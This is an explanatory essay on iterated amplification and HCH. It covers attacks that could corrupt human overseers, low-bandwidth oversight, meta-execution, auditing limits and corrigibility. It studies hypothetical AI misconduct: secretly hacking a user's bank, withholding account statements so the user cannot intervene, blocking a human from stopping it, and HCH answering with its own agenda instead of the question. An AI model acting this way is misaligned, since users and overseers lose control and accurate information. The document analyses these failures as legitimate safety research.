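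Take some computation C, such as a trained network, and let A[C] be an organisation whose resources depend on how complex C is. An observer finds out what A[C] believes by asking. For C, she may use any reasonable method of attributing beliefs. If a chess program sacrifices its queen, for example, she may infer that it "believes" the resulting position is winning. Write 𝔼 for the observer's own expectations, 𝔼¹ for those of the organisation and 𝔼² for those she attributes to C. The organisation dominates C, in her eyes, if

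𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In other words, she trusts the organisation even after she hears what C believes. If she learns that the organisation gives the bakery's supplier a 20 percent chance of going bankrupt and C gives it 60 percent, her own estimate should be about 20. The organisation is universal if it dominates every C in this way. Christiano presents the definition as preliminary.

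This standard is demanding because there may be good reason to trust C. Suppose C searches through a huge number of simple programs, keeps one that labels a set of training photographs correctly, and applies it to new ones. Perhaps nobody knows why the program works, but its record is a good reason to believe its labels, so the organisation can't ignore them. If the program makes deductions from hidden rules, the staff may be able to follow the deductions, check how well the rules explain the training data and adopt them. If it simulates a room atom by atom, they have to work out what the atoms imply about the people in the room. Christiano doesn't prove that HCH can do all this, and he doubts that it could if its members read whatever reached them.

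Supporters have also offered a more intuitive argument, which uses Fermat's last theorem. (The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.) It asks the reader to accept four assumptions:

- Someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years.
- Someone with an IQ of 160 could make as much progress in 100 years as that person makes in one.
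- Someone with an IQ of 140 could do in 100 years what the person with 160 does in one.
- Someone with an IQ of 120 could do in 100 years what the person with 140 does in one.

So someone with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years. The argument is meant to show that people have poor intuitions about what so much time could achieve.

The starting figure has some support, since people with IQs under 180 presumably made most of the progress in mathematics. The argument depends more on there being a rate of exchange, though its exact value hardly matters. Even at 10,000 years for one, the total would be two quadrillion years, which is still finite. But if the proof needs an idea that a person with an IQ of 120 can never grasp, no number of years is enough. Setting any rate assumes that no such idea exists, which is what the argument was supposed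 to make plausible.

The chain also includes no reason to stop at 120. With more steps it would reach small children and eventually chimpanzees, and Christiano thinks chimpanzees are not universal. He thinks most humans above some threshold of intelligence are universal. He may be right, but the chain would look just as convincing if the threshold were 150.

Even if every step of the argument held, it would concern one person who lives for two billion years and remembers them. To work for as long, at 2,000 hours a year, an organisation would need 16 trillion 15-minute shifts, and no worker would learn more than is possible in one shift. A reader can try a small version of this by picking a problem from a textbook that is too advanced for her and asking whether she could solve it in 15 minutes by delegating to people who don't know the subject either and have 15 minutes each.

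Some abilities are clearly lost when the work is divided. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano discusses an example from Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme. Someone who learned French from thousands of examples may be able to translate a sentence but not to explain how she does it. If no member of the group sees the whole sentence, the translation will be worse than hers. Christiano accepts that after enough rounds the group may know no French at all, and might only be able to recommend a dictionary. He thinks this could be tolerable if the group has learned to make good use of knowledge outside itself, including that of human experts.

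### Copies or a mixed staff

The obvious way to supply missing knowledge is to hire specialists. A solicitor might take a minute to recognise a clause that copies of the baker would need a whole branch of the tree to decipher. Specialists also make universality easier to achieve, because the definition depends on who is judging. Christiano points out that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. An organisation made up only of copies of Alice has the same problem, but he has less reason to reject its answers if it also employs people who know what he knows.

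But copies understand one another better. When the bakery's reader describes the other four sections as "ordinary", a copy of her knows how bad a clause would have to be before she stopped using that word. A solicitor may use it for anything a court would enforce. Mixed staff need longer notes to avoid such misunderstandings, and longer notes take up more of the same 15 minutes.

Ought acknowledges that a real system has to divide its work among people whose knowledge, motivation and abilities differ, and that it must somehow assess and reward them. It proposes occasionally picking out a contribution and asking the group what the reward for it should be. The system would then learn to predict the results of these thorough assessments from signals that are easier to collect, and use the predictions to reward the other contributions. The human in the scheme now includes a system for rewarding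 workers, who may learn to improve those signals without improving their work.

The two kinds of staff also fail differently. *Universality and security amplification* separates chance failures from attacks, which are inputs that make a normally cooperative person stop cooperating. A large group of copies of Christiano can outvote one that turns destructive at random on one day in a million, but voting doesn't protect against a clever argument for sabotaging the work, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade the others.

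The argument may persuade only some members of a mixed staff. If it works on one worker in a hundred and each question goes to a single worker, about 1 percent of the answers to that argument will be corrupt. If three workers chosen at random answer and the majority decides, the figure falls to about 3 in 10,000. A majority vote among copies of one worker doesn't help, because the argument persuades either all of them or none. Without the vote, hiring more kinds of people mainly gives an attacker more kinds of people to try, and one vulnerable worker near the top of the tree may be enough to corrupt the final answer.

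### Mistakes and the written record

An organisation of this kind has one clear safety advantage over a person who thinks alone for years. Workers communicate only in writing, so an auditor can open any workspace and see what question came in, what the helpers replied and what the worker made of it. Workers can't carry a grudge or a plan into the next shift without writing it down, although a message could still hide one.

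However, each worker has only a small share of the responsibility. Suppose the top worker in the multiplication asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019 and forgets the remaining 1. Her helpers get both products right, another helper adds them correctly, and she returns 1,756,650, which is 5,019 too low. None of the helpers could have caught the mistake, because none of them saw the number 351. Ought makes the general point that a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and a mistake in the middle can do so if the people who use the result aren't careful. A worker can reduce her responsibility by doing very little herself and passing on the rest, but she still has to choose how to split the task, which is where the top worker went wrong here.

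Small error rates also add up. If each question is split among ten helpers and the tree has three levels below the top, it contains 1,111 tasks. At an average of one mistake per thousand tasks, the chance of at least one mistake is about two in three. Many mistakes will do no harm, but a larger group depends more on its members checking one another's work.

Ought proposes workspaces that stay open after someone has replied, so that later workers can correct mistakes. A question such as "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" starts with the answer "I don't know". Workers then visit the page one after another, and each makes a small improvement or passes. When someone changes an answer, the system marks the page above as stale so that another worker will revise it, and it does the same for the page below when someone rewords a subquestion. A later visitor to the multiplication could notice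 the missing 1 and correct the total. Since no worker sees more than one page, an algorithm rather than a person has to decide which page gets attention next.

The tree as a whole can go wrong even when every worker acts sensibly on what she can see, so checking pages one at a time can miss the failure. This is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that a bureaucracy of good people need not behave like a good person. To help catch such failures, Ought suggests a command called Reflect, which turns the entire tree into data behind a pointer. Workers can then ask how the budget was used, or whether any part of the tree searched through more than a million possibilities. A worker who doesn't know which unit of measurement would be useful can also have someone examine the questions above hers in the tree instead of going back to ask.

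The inspectors are the same sort of people under the same limits. Checking a huge computation in 15-minute pieces may be as hard as any other problem the group can't yet solve. Ought recognises that this may be circular: the group could repair its weaknesses if it could reason well about large computations, but it may need to repair them before it can reason that well.

Outside inspectors could only sample a tree of 1,111,111 tasks, which at 15 minutes each represents about 139 years of full-time work. Training then removes most of the record. By the time H judges the bakery's whole contract, M₁ answers the question about each section in a single step, and the questions about individual clauses remain only in the previous round's training data.

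## The human as a restricted reader or a written rulebook

In an organisation of workers who each work for only fifteen minutes, each worker can still read anything she is given. If a supplier hides a paragraph in a contract that is clever enough to turn its reader against the bakery, some worker will read the whole paragraph. Christiano came to think this was too dangerous in a system that keeps getting more capable, and in October 2016 he proposed limiting what the human may read.

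Many people who followed Christiano's work missed the change. In March of that year, Wei Dai had described H to Christiano as something like a person uploaded to a computer who gets one day to think and then starts afresh, and Christiano hadn't objected. In the later proposal, H might see only two words. Dai later wrote that he wished Christiano had published a warning, in big letters, telling readers to throw out their old intuitions.

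### High and low bandwidth

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, named the two versions high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person receives an input and has between fifteen minutes and a day to handle it. She may read as much of it as she can in that time, along with the results of any tasks she delegates, and her main job is to try to help. In low-bandwidth oversight, she may read only items from a finite set, both in the original question and in every answer from a helper. She can pass other material along but can't look at it.

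The bakery's reader has been a high-bandwidth overseer so far. She read clauses, then reports on sections, and she knew she was working for a bakery. Under low-bandwidth oversight, she might see only "Is [a] longer than [b]?", where [a] and [b] point to two notice periods, and never learn that there was a contract.

Because the set is finite, developers could in principle show H every item in it, write down what she does each time, and use the list instead of her. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

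He also warns against mixing up the evidence for the two versions. Christiano considers the version with the restricted reader most likely to work, and most people have no intuitions about that version. Someone who finds the scheme plausible because they picture a sensible person reading for an afternoon therefore shouldn't count Christiano's optimism as further support.

### Why restrict a careful reader?

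The danger is an attack that would corrupt every copy of H at once, so a majority vote among them couldn't outweigh it. Reliability amplification doesn't help either, because it combines agents that fail rarely and by chance. Saunders suggests that an attack might be a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, or a human counterpart of the altered images that fool image classifiers. The first copy to read it could pass it on in her answers. An enemy might plant the attack, or it might arise by accident, which is more likely in a larger tree.

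Nobody has found an input that does this to a careful, well-briefed person. The evidence on ordinary persuasion is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for the position, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers measured each effect against a control group who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

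The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points more than randomly chosen online workers did, and 5.6 points more than the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. Later, 43 of the debaters had about eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by less than 7 pence.

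The most useful result for deciding how much H should read is that the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. The limits also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and readers could hardly tell which claims were false.

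Narrowing the channel removed the AI's advantage but didn't make the AI harmless. The restricted version still shifted opinion by nearly ten points, about as much as a coached champion. It also used about 350 words per conversation, far more than a low-bandwidth overseer would see.

The study is much weaker evidence about trained overseers. Its participants were paid survey takers with no training in resisting persuasion, no assistants to check claims for them and no particular reason to be on their guard. A shift of a dozen points on a policy question is also much less drastic than sabotaging one's employer. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), which suggests that expertise may help a little. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from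 12.9 points to 1.9. Such a decline would help little in amplification, where H writes her answer at once and the developers train a model on it.

Of the people who had opposed their assigned position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, so a mixed staff drawn from this group would have had members on both sides.

Developers could let H read freely and have an AI assistant screen what reaches her. Christiano has defended this idea for people who face manipulation in ordinary life. If an attacker writes many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead its target, a defender with equal ability can make the same prediction and flag the message. Dai asked how the assistant would tell a manipulative conversation about ethics from an honest one that changes someone's mind. Nobody has a reliable test for bad philosophical reasoning, so the assistant may miss the same errors as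 H. Restricting H to small inputs avoids the need to recognise attacks, provided that every possible attack is too big to fit in one.

### How splitting a question could make it safer

Security amplification is an attempt to take agents that certain inputs can corrupt and combine them into a group that is harder to corrupt than any member. Christiano's plan requires a measure of how complex a question is. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k⁰ be the complexity at which questions become too simple to split any further. He hopes that k⁰ is smaller than kᴬ. If it is, the group can split anything it receives until every piece is too simple to be an attack, and only then let anyone read a piece. Corrupting the group would then require an attack with complexity above kᴬ. Developers could keep building groups out of such groups, raising the threshold each time,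 until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

For the measure of complexity, Christiano imagines that someone asks him to pick a question at random. He might type random characters, think of something that happened to him that week, or use any other method that isn't deliberately malicious. Write µ(Q) for the probability that he ends up with question Q. Its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

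With base-2 logarithms, complexity is measured in bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20. Complexity measures how hard someone would have to search for an attack, since finding one of k bits takes about 2ᵏ random draws. It differs from length, since a polite three-line email can be simpler than a short string of random characters.

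Half the time, Christiano picks his question in a special way: he draws a random question and then takes one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. This makes it possible to calculate when splitting helps. Suppose that subquestion Q′ could have come from any of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and that each of these splits into N subquestions. Then

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

The 2 is there because he uses this method only half the time, and the N because he has to pick Q′ from among N subquestions. Now let Q be the question that Q′ really came from. Q′ is simpler than Q if µ(Q′) is larger than µ(Q), and the formula guarantees this whenever

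µ(Q) / [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] < 1/2N.

The left side is the chance that someone who saw only Q′ would guess its parent correctly. With 16 subquestions, that chance has to be below 1 in 32, or 2⁻⁵, so each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

For example, suppose a question about the bakery's contract has a complexity of 40 bits. One of its 16 subquestions is "How many days' notice does [a] require?", which could just as easily have come from a thousand other questions about contracts. Its probability is then at least 1,000/32, or about 31 times, that of its parent, so its complexity is at most about 35 bits. But if H includes the names of the bakery and the supplier in the subquestion, it may have only one possible parent. The formula then allows a complexity of up to 45 bits, so the subquestion may be more complex than its parent.

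Christiano is sure that this isn't the right definition and expects someone to find a better one. Still, the calculation shows what security requires. A subquestion is safe to read because it contains so little information about where it came from, but a worker who is trying to be helpful usually wants that information.

### Meta-execution

Christiano's procedure for splitting questions is called meta-execution. Pointers already let a worker handle a contract without opening it. Meta-execution also puts the question itself behind pointers, so nobody has to read even the original request.

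The first worker sees a message along the lines of "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" She can open a pointer, start a new helper, send a helper a message and see his reply, or finish by writing a reply of her own. For the bakery, the work might begin like this:

1. The first worker starts a helper and asks, "What kind of thing is [blue]?"
2. He opens it and sees "a request, worded as [green], about document [purple]". He opens neither pointer, and replies that it is a request about [purple] with the wording [green].
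3. She asks another helper, "What would a good response to [green] have to establish about [purple]?" He opens [green] one phrase at a time and hands each phrase to someone else.
4. Many steps later, a worker sees "Is [a] longer than [b]?", opens two pointers, finds 90 and 10, and replies "yes".

The finished answer is also a tree of messages, which someone has to turn into text. The system asks for the first character of the text, then for that character's code number, then whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd. The letter T has the code 84, which takes seven even-or-odd questions to determine. If a reply isn't "yes" or "no", the system asks again. A worker at this level can't insert a persuasive paragraph into the output and doesn't need to read one.

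Christiano considered three kinds of weakness that an attacker might exploit. A magic phrase makes the reader fail badly as soon as she sees it. An unreasonably compelling argument convinces her when it shouldn't. An appeal to a broken intuition exploits a single step of her reasoning that she can't split. Meta-execution looks most promising against the first two, because a phrase or argument may stop working when different people read different parts of it. It looks less promising against the third, which would fit inside a single part. Christiano said he couldn't argue convincingly that meta-execution would deal with any of the three.

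It could remove only weaknesses that come from the human. Distillation may add new ones, since a model trained on careful answers can still respond badly to unusual inputs that would not have troubled any worker.

### Two words or seven

Everything then depends on how complex the simplest attack is. Christiano considers a thoughtful AI researcher who has been briefed on every danger that her colleagues can think of. He would feel fairly safe relying on a set of 10⁸ questions to contain no attack on her, and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. He doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin. The first number corresponds to about 27 bits and the second to about 100. Saunders worked out how much H could read at each limit:

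| What H reads | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The first row is easy to check, because there are 10,000 × 10,000, or 10⁸, two-word phrases. In ordinary English, the same amount of information covers more words because the language is predictable. After "thank you very", for example, the next word adds little information.

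Christiano thinks developers could test the lower limit directly. Someone who writes a candidate question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to produce 10⁸. However, he suspects that testers who deliberately looked for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as by random drawing, which would cut the 50 years to between five years and eighteen days. Developers could also mix the test questions in with ordinary training questions and, if one turned out to be an attack, try to prepare H against it.

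Even the full 50 years of random testing could miss some attacks. If an attack comes up on average once in 10⁸ draws, there is about a 37 percent chance that 10⁸ draws will miss it, and reducing that chance to 5 percent takes three times as many draws. Testing is infeasible at the upper limit of 10³⁰ questions, which would take ten people 5 × 10²³ years, or 5 × 10²⁰ years with a thousandfold improvement. If H needs to read seven words to do her job, developers will have to rely on an argument that those inputs are safe.

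### A worker, a table and a manual

If H can read only a few words at a time, her good character does less to make the system safe. Saunders described three ways to picture her. They differ in whether safety depends on H or on researchers who prepared the rules beforehand.

In Saunders's first picture, H is Bob, whom the developers hire through an online marketplace for small tasks. Bob reads a question of reasonable length, thinks briefly, asks other workers some subquestions and writes an answer. The system relies mainly on Bob's judgement. If it is safe, that is because he means well and thinks as people do, and because the messages are in plain language that others can monitor. Saunders considers this picture incomplete because nothing in it stops a huge organisation of Bobs, however decent, from handing control, by accident or on purpose, to a process that none of them understands.

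In the second picture, H is a lookup table instead of a worker. A team of safety researchers, led by Alice, writes down 100 million questions that they believe cover all human reasoning. For each question, they write the subquestions to ask and simple code to combine the replies. The system is only as safe as these rules. Alice would defend it by citing her team's expertise, proofs about the rules and demonstrations that the rules work. At five minutes per entry, writing the table would take more than 4,000 years of full-time work.

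In the third picture, Alice's team writes a manual, and Bob studies and applies it. The team knows from many experiments how people like Bob behave after reading it. Saunders calls Bob a compressed lookup table. Nobody could write out the German translation of every possible ten-word English sentence, but a school can train someone to produce any of them on request. Bob fills in what the manual leaves out, for instance when he recognises a misspelled word. Alice still makes the important decisions, before Bob sees any questions.

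A commenter worried that small differences in how workers understand words would add up as messages passed from one to the next, as in Chinese whispers. Saunders accepted that this needs an answer. A manual can give definitions and examples, and the people who write a table can agree on what their terms mean, but workers like the first Bob have neither a manual nor agreed terms.

A low-bandwidth overseer is much closer to the table or the manual than to the hired worker. Saunders says that in the restricted version, people first work out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learns from that reasoning, whereas iterated amplification is usually described as an AI that learns to reason from people.

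### What is lost when nobody sees the whole sentence

Restricting H this tightly also keeps people from using skills they can't explain. Dai gives the case of a translator who learned French from examples. She can use what she knows only by reading a sentence, so if she and her colleagues each see just a word or two, none of them can use the skill.

When Dai asked how a group would split up a translation, Christiano sketched a procedure for a twenty-word sentence. There are nineteen places to cut the sentence in two. For each cut, the group asks what each half could mean and how plausible each combination of meanings is. It analyzes each half in the same way. Other workers ask whether a phrase is an idiom, or search a database for similar constructions. Saunders suggested that a worker might see a single word with pointers to the text on either side of it. If she knows that the word has two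 meanings, she can send the question on twice, once for each meaning. She can't tell which meaning fits, but others can investigate that.

Dai wasn't persuaded that this would match the best translation software. The only method he could think of was for each worker to act as a "human neuron", carrying out one small step of a neural network's arithmetic without using anything she knew about languages. Christiano thought the simple approach would probably work. He had often played a game in which someone names a task that seems impossible to split and he proposes a way to split it, and he found it very hard to get stuck.

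He had also tried three rounds of a similar game with pictures, inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two players disagree about what an image shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointy ears, and defends this by saying that two lines meet at a certain angle at the edge of the left ear. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believes that the honest player can win this quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same claims in reverse to recognise the cat. Saunders points out that this looks nothing like the way a person sees a cat. Three rounds are also weak evidence for a general claim about tacit skill.

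Even if a group can rebuild a lost skill, it may have to learn something harder first. To translate by explicit analysis, for example, a model has to master linguistics. At the time of the 2018 exchange, machine learning could learn translation from pairs of sentences but couldn't do linguistics, so a scheme that required both would have fallen behind its competitors. That example is dated, since current language models can discuss grammar as well as translate, but Dai gave another. A model might learn to predict some property of a molecule directly from measurements, while a group that splits up the problem has to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics. Christiano agreed that the difficulty of intermediate skills is a general limit on iterated amplification. If a shortcut works and nobody knows why, he would want the system to use it and would need a separate argument that it is safe.

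### Can H still understand what people want?

A poor translation is tolerable, but Dai worried more that the same thing would happen to the abilities that are supposed to make the system safe. Suppose the bakery's owner writes, "Get me out of this contract as fast as you can." Someone who reads the whole message and knows what small businesses are like will assume she doesn't want a lawsuit, but a worker who sees only "fast" and two pointers has no way to infer that.

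Dai found that when he tries to be helpful in Christiano's sense, he builds a picture of the other person from everything he knows about her and about people in general. He uses it to work out what she meant, then looks for an action that does what she asked, respects her values and, above all, keeps her in control. He can't spell out most of this, just as a translator can't spell out most of what they know about French. If a system splits the work into tiny pieces, Dai expects the overseer to take requests too literally without noticing, because it often takes a good grasp of a language to see that a sentence is ambiguous.

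The system could learn these things from outside, by reading books or asking people. Dai saw two problems with this. First, if the restricted workers do little more than carry out literal instructions, it isn't clear why developers should use them instead of training a model on the books directly. Second, the people whom the system consults are as vulnerable as H was. Asking them long questions that need long answers may corrupt them, and the system would then learn from their corrupted answers. Breaking the questions into fragments would keep the system from learning what they know. Dai concluded that there was no clear way he could see for a system to learn corrigibility safely.

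Christiano called this a reasonable objection but not a decisive one. He mainly replied that misunderstanding someone is different from working against her. Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks its user's bank because it doesn't know that she would object. Christiano considers this a failure of competence, and an easy one to avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that she would stop it. That would require it to do something actively wrong, and he thinks ruling out active wrongs is much more feasible than ruling out every possible mistake. Saunders added that causing harm on purpose probably takes more competence than seeing that one shouldn't.

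Christiano also never expected the restricted H to be good at understanding people. He hopes for a small core of reasoning that, as developers amplify it, gets better at noticing ambiguities and modelling the user without starting to work against them. Dai feared that until such a system had improved enough, it would either have to refuse any request that required understanding people or make far more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't think it would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, because many things besides understanding the user affect how dangerous an assistant is.

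The reply lowers the standard H has to meet, since she no longer has to know what the bakery's owner wants. But some worker still has to notice when a step would deceive the owner. A plan to deceive someone can consist of steps that each look innocent, so whether a worker can notice the deception from two words, or even seven, is as uncertain as whether she can translate from them.

### The hard problems come back

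A person who reads a summary of a difficult decision may decide well without a theory of how to decide, but a table contains only what its developers put into it. Saunders lists what developers would have to work out first: how to split tasks into tiny pieces without losing ability or corrigibility, what exactly "corrigible" means, and what makes one piece of philosophical reasoning better than another. Even a question as natural as "What does the user want?" can go wrong, depending on what the group does with the answer. With high-bandwidth oversight, developers could leave at least some of this to sensible people while the system is running. Working through the restricted version made Saunders more nervous about Christiano's approach.

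Daniel Dewey thought iterated amplification would probably cope better with unexpected problems than the approach of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was trying to find formal answers to questions such as how an ideal agent should make decisions. He reasoned that amplification would learn from people how to reason, so researchers wouldn't need to find and solve every critical problem of reasoning in advance. Dai said that with a lookup table, researchers need to solve those problems in advance again. The same is true of Bob to the extent that he only applies what the manual says.

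Saunders partly agreed, but replied that a table can be far larger than a formal theory, so it can contain a lot of redundancy. Its authors could automatically add a misspelled version of every question, along with a thousand sanity checks to flag errors. Bob can also catch some mistakes that the manual doesn't mention, though a worker who sees only two words has few chances to do so. The authors would still need to foresee every way the reasoning might fail, or at least provide a process for correcting it.

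Dai also asked why, if H only carries out rules, developers wouldn't program the rules into a computer and leave her out. Christiano said they might well do so. They would still need amplification and distillation, because the right rules might be hopelessly slow to run, and a model trained on their results could be fast enough to compete. And even an H who reads very little can express much more than anyone could program by hand.

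He is unsure which kind of H the scheme would end up with. He thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 percent chance it will use an explicit core of reasoning that people understand. Otherwise it will use a messy core learned from people, and its developers will have to trust answers to millions of small questions without a theory of why those answers add up to good reasoning.

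## How the human's values and judgement enter the answers

Suppose the bakery's owner asks the system to invest the $60,000 she has saved. The developers chose H, who has never met her. H's values and judgement can still affect her money in four ways.

H has goals of her own. She may dislike tobacco companies and leave out every fund that holds their shares, without mentioning it. She also has beliefs about the owner's goals. If she assumes that the owner is saving for retirement, she will favour a share fund that returns 7 percent in an average year and can fall by 30 percent in a bad one. But the owner may need $50,000 in two years for a new oven. One bad year in the fund would leave the owner with $42,000, while two years in a savings account at 3 percent would give her about $63,700.

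The way H splits the question affects the answer even when she has no opinion on the subject. If she asks her assistants only about returns, fees and taxes, the answer will leave out the oven. H also approves or rejects results. A model trained on her approval learns to produce plans that she scores well, so if she likes reports with smooth charts, it may come to favour investments whose losses take a long time to show.

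Each route needs its own remedy. Developers can choose an H whose private goals are harmless, but she may still misjudge what the owner wants, and only asking the owner can correct that. An auditor may spot a missing subquestion in the written record. A misleading report requires more investigation than H had time for. The routes are hard to tell apart after distillation. If the model recommends a portfolio without tobacco shares, the owner can't tell whether H disliked tobacco, H thought the owner disliked it, or nobody asked.

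### Corrigibility before values

Many researchers have hoped to solve such problems by value learning, in which a system works out its user's values from what she says and does, and then acts on them. Christiano asks for less. In an interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, he calls a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its user wants. Such a system can still be wrong about what she wants. He therefore asks H to be corrigible, which includes keeping the owner informed and able to change course. If the system tells the owner that it has assumed she is saving for retirement, she can mention the oven and correct the mistake in a minute.

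Christiano's plan has three parts, all of which were still aims when he described it. Developers must find a way to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour. Researchers must establish whether corrigibility creates a "basin of attraction", in which a roughly corrigible system helps its users correct it and moves closer to what they want. The system must also be competent enough to start inside that basin.

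Control matters to him partly because of the kind of failure he expects by default. He told Filan that it resembles the situation of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens and can't work out whom to hold accountable. A system could know this person's values perfectly and still leave them in that situation.

An AI's good intentions don't guarantee that the user stays in control. Saunders gives the example of a user who doesn't mind if his AI hacks a bank, provided that he stays out of jail. The AI underestimates the police and he goes to jail, so he has lost control even though the AI never worked against him. Saunders thought developers might be able to guarantee good intentions even in the worst case, because they would only need to check how H handles a limited set of basic questions. That check can't guarantee good consequences, because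 those also depend on things like how clever the police are.

Another participant in the discussion, zhukeepa, argued that corrigibility depends on more knowledge of values than it seems to. A corrigible system has to check with its user before it does anything momentous, so it must recognise what she would consider momentous, even in situations unlike its training. Christiano disagreed, keeping the definition of corrigibility narrow. He said a system might overlook a moral stake entirely, for example by running simulations of minds that suffer. That mistake could destroy a great deal of value, but it wouldn't make the system incorrigible.

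### Two innocent questions

H can also produce incorrigible behaviour without meaning to. In Christiano's example, someone in the tree asks, "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. The next question is "What behavior is best according to those values?" A helpful person might easily ask either one.

Suppose the owner is described as wanting as much money as possible in ten years. At 7 percent a year, her $60,000 in savings would grow to about $118,000. The workers who take the next question compare two plans that both put everything into the share fund. One plan sends the owner monthly statements. The workers estimate an even chance that she would panic and sell in a bad year, which would leave her with $70,000, so this plan is worth $94,000 on average. The other plan sends her nothing until the ten years are up, and is worth $118,000. Judged by the description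 of her values, the better plan is the one that leaves her without information about her savings for ten years.

Saunders tried to identify what had gone wrong. If the system tells the user that it is pursuing its estimate of her values, she may correct it, and a correction lowers its score on that estimate. He suggested that the danger arises when the workers on the later question understand the user better than those on the earlier one did. In the owner's case, someone understood her well enough to predict that she would sell, but whoever described her values had missed the reason. Saunders thought the result might be acceptable if both answers drew on the same picture of the user, or if the workers looked for a reasonably good plan instead of the best one. Christiano thought neither change was enough, and said that asking which behaviour is best according to some values would never be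 robustly corrigible, even with a very good model of the user and very mild optimization.

Wei Dai asked what H should do instead. Christiano revised the question to treat V as H's best guess about the user's values and to ask what H should do given that guess. Learning more about the user was worthless under the original wording, because the description of her values already determined which plan was best, but it may now be the most useful thing H can do. For example, if there is a one-in-five chance that she needs her money soon, H can message her to find out.

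Dai had assumed that the original version already allowed for uncertainty, since ignoring it seemed too obvious a mistake. He guessed that more than 80 percent of readers had also misunderstood the example. He asked why the repaired question doesn't just reduce to value learning that accounts for uncertainty.

Christiano replied that uncertainty isn't enough. A system that gives "retirement" a probability of 80 percent and "oven" 20 percent might treat them as two bets and divide the money between them. H also has to remember that V is supposed to be the owner's values, which is why the owner's reply counts as evidence about V. H can then work backwards from V to the steps that would achieve it, but she should recognise that some steps are bad, such as preventing a meddlesome human from stopping her. Recognising this would rule out withholding the statements.

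Dai accepted that blocking such steps made the scheme at least a non-standard kind of value learning. The system estimates values, and corrigibility limits what it may do with the estimate. But the limit works only if H recognises bad steps, and Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. He also expected that a corrigible tree would have to be larger to reach the same performance, though he hoped the trained model would need little extra compute.

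Christiano imagined V as a large tree of messages. One message might say that in situations like x the user mostly cares about y, but that this could change if the system were able to influence z, where x, y and z each stand for another large tree. Dai pointed out that standard decision theory doesn't explain how to update such an object or make decisions with it. He asked whether H would need a theory of value before training began, whether the system would develop one, or whether it would improvise. Christiano expected it to improvise, as people do, and to become more formal over time. Dai worried that improvising might work much worse for the system than for people, who can rely on a tacit sense of what others value.

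### Is HCH an agent or a tool?

The simplest argument for trusting HCH is that H wouldn't deceive the people who ask her questions, so a tree of copies of H wouldn't either. A commenter on one defence of HCH objected that someone might do things with a trillion dollars that they would never do otherwise, and a tree of copies gives H resources that no person has ever had. Her values may stay the same while her goals change, because her goals depend on what she is able to do. The commenter concluded that HCH is an agent and not a tool, and that it would lie, manipulate people or refuse to answer wherever H would do so with the same resources.

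Suppose H knows that writing "42" will save the world and that any other output will doom it. If someone asks her for the capital of France, she writes "42", and so does a faithful HCH. In a more ordinary case, an altruist who is asked a trivial question describes a cure for a cancer instead of answering. People could also ask HCH to choose the questions, but the commenter said this would make the people the tool.

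The philosopher who had written the defence replied that HCH only needs to be a meek research assistant that works on whatever people ask, however foolish. People could then use it to design a better system. The commenter didn't object to a meek assistant but saw no argument that the scheme would produce one. HCH is supposed to be safe because it imitates a person, and that reason doesn't apply where developers want it to be meeker than the person. Checking that each answer keeps to the task wouldn't change H's motives. If she can't write "42", she will look for another way to convey it. She might also be tempted suddenly, for instance when someone asks the system for the last piece of a design for a far more powerful AI.

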